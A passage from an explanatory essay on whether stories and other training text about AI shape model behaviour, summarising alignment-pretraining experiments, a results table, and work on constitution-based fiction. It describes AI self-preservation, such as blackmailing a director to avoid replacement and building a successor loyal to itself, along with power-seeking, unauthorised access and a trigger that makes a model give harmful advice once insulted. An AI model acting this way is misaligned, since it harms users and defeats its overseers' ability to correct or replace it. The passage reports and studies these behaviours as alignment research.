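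The story is consistent with Yudkowsky's essay if it only illustrates arguments he makes separately. But the standard he set for *The Matrix* still applies, since Sable wins because its authors decided it would. A scenario is more useful than a film when its authors have tried to make every step plausible, because critics can then say which step they reject, as Steckler does with the idea that AI could quickly take over an army. If the scenario gives dates, readers can also check it against events. None of this makes the whole sequence probable, and a hopeful scenario in which every AI remains obedient would be no better supported.

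### What models learn from stories

Stories can affect how AI behaves even if they are implausible. A language model first learns to predict the next words in an enormous collection of text, including novels, film plots and essays about AI risk. To predict well, it has to learn how many kinds of character speak and act. Developers then train it to be an assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) summarises one account, in which this later training assembles the assistant from characters the model has already learned. If most of the AI characters in its training text betray their owners, a model told that it is an AI may predict betrayal and so produce it. Turner, who proved the power-seeking theorems, calls this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment".

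Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training small language models from scratch on text that differed only in what it said about AI. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's text and added invented documents about AI behaving badly or well to other models' text. When added throughout training, these documents made up about 1% of the text. The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of situations. One question, based on the passage about Agent-4, was whether a model designing its successor would make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own.

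The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The added documents covered the situations in the "matched" questions but not those in the "new" ones. The last column gives results on matched questions after the models also received ordinary assistant training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Matched | New | Matched, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
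| Ordinary amount | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Bad behaviour added at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |

This is good evidence that text about AI affects what a model predicts an AI will do. Adding good examples helped far more than removing discussion of AI, so developers need not keep the subject out of training data. Contrary to the simple theory, the model given text about bad behaviour throughout its training behaved better than the ordinary one after assistant training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

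The results are weaker evidence about fiction, because the text the researchers removed also included news and research papers, and science fiction was only one of several kinds of document they added. Stories alone, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a cheerful and steadfast AI companion, worked much less well than the mixed documents. This may be because most of the words in the stories were about plot and scenery, or because the mixed documents were so similar to the test.

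OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, gives some support to the second explanation. Researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, about either good or bad behaviour, and then trained it to reason. On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the documents had the expected effect, though a smaller one. In most conversational tests, the good and bad documents led to similar results. When the model acted as an agent, neither kind made a significant difference on average. Since the argument about power-seeking is about agents, this seriously limits what stories can explain.

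### Stories about well-behaved AI

Anthropic had more success with fiction. Kutasov and colleagues think the role Claude 4 adopted in the blackmail test most likely came from science fiction, so they had a model write stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. They described the AI's reasons as well as its actions, and often showed it setting boundaries or staying calm under pressure.

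Adding about 12,000 of these stories to documents about the constitution reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with using the documents alone. A larger mixture of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with the documents, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter, and suspect that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work. Stories may not be essential, since Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, reduced this kind of misbehaviour with documents that discussed how a model should behave.

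These results don't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without addressing the original cause, as aspirin does for headaches. To test the cause directly, researchers would have to train a model without the science fiction and see whether it still blackmailed people.

Stories that teach an AI harmful behavior might not be about AI. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people, 100 of which featured a helpful character who starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. The same model trained only on stories without such a character gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time. In other experiments, models picked up habits more readily from helpful characters than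 from dismissive ones, apparently because the helpful ones were more like the assistant. If this holds more widely, a story about a devoted secretary who quietly takes revenge could affect an assistant more than one about a murderous robot, and a filter for stories about evil machines would miss it.

### Imitation or instrumental reasoning

Suppose the freight AI threatens a director who plans to replace it. It may have worked out that it can't deliver parcels once it is gone and made the threat as a means to that goal, as the convergence thesis predicts. Or it may be copying what AI characters do in stories when someone plans to replace them. Those characters often explain that they must survive to complete their mission, so the AI might give the same justification in either case. Its written reasoning would then be poor evidence of which explanation was right.

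We can distinguish reasoning about means from imitating a fictional character by changing the situation. If the AI is using threats as a means of getting parcels delivered, it should stop making them when its replacement would deliver the parcels just as well, and dramatic details such as the director's affair shouldn't affect its behavior. If it is imitating a character, those details should affect its behavior more than whether the parcels get delivered. By this standard, the blackmail looks more like imitation, and the forbidden shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* look more like reasoning about means.

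The remedies differ too. Developers may be able to correct imitation by changing what a model reads, and imitation need not get worse as models become more capable. But an AI that reasons well about how to achieve its goals could work out for itself that control is useful, even if it had never read a story about a rebellious machine.

The two causes can also combine. Training data includes Omohundro and Bostrom as well as novels, and models may learn from it that clever agents seek power as a means to other goals. An AI that applied this lesson to a new situation would be reasoning instrumentally, even though it had learned to do so from text. Researchers could test how much this text matters by taking a model that has seen almost nothing about AI, training it on long tasks, and checking whether it seeks access that nobody gave it. Tice and colleagues already have models that have seen almost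 nothing about AI, but these are too weak to work as agents.
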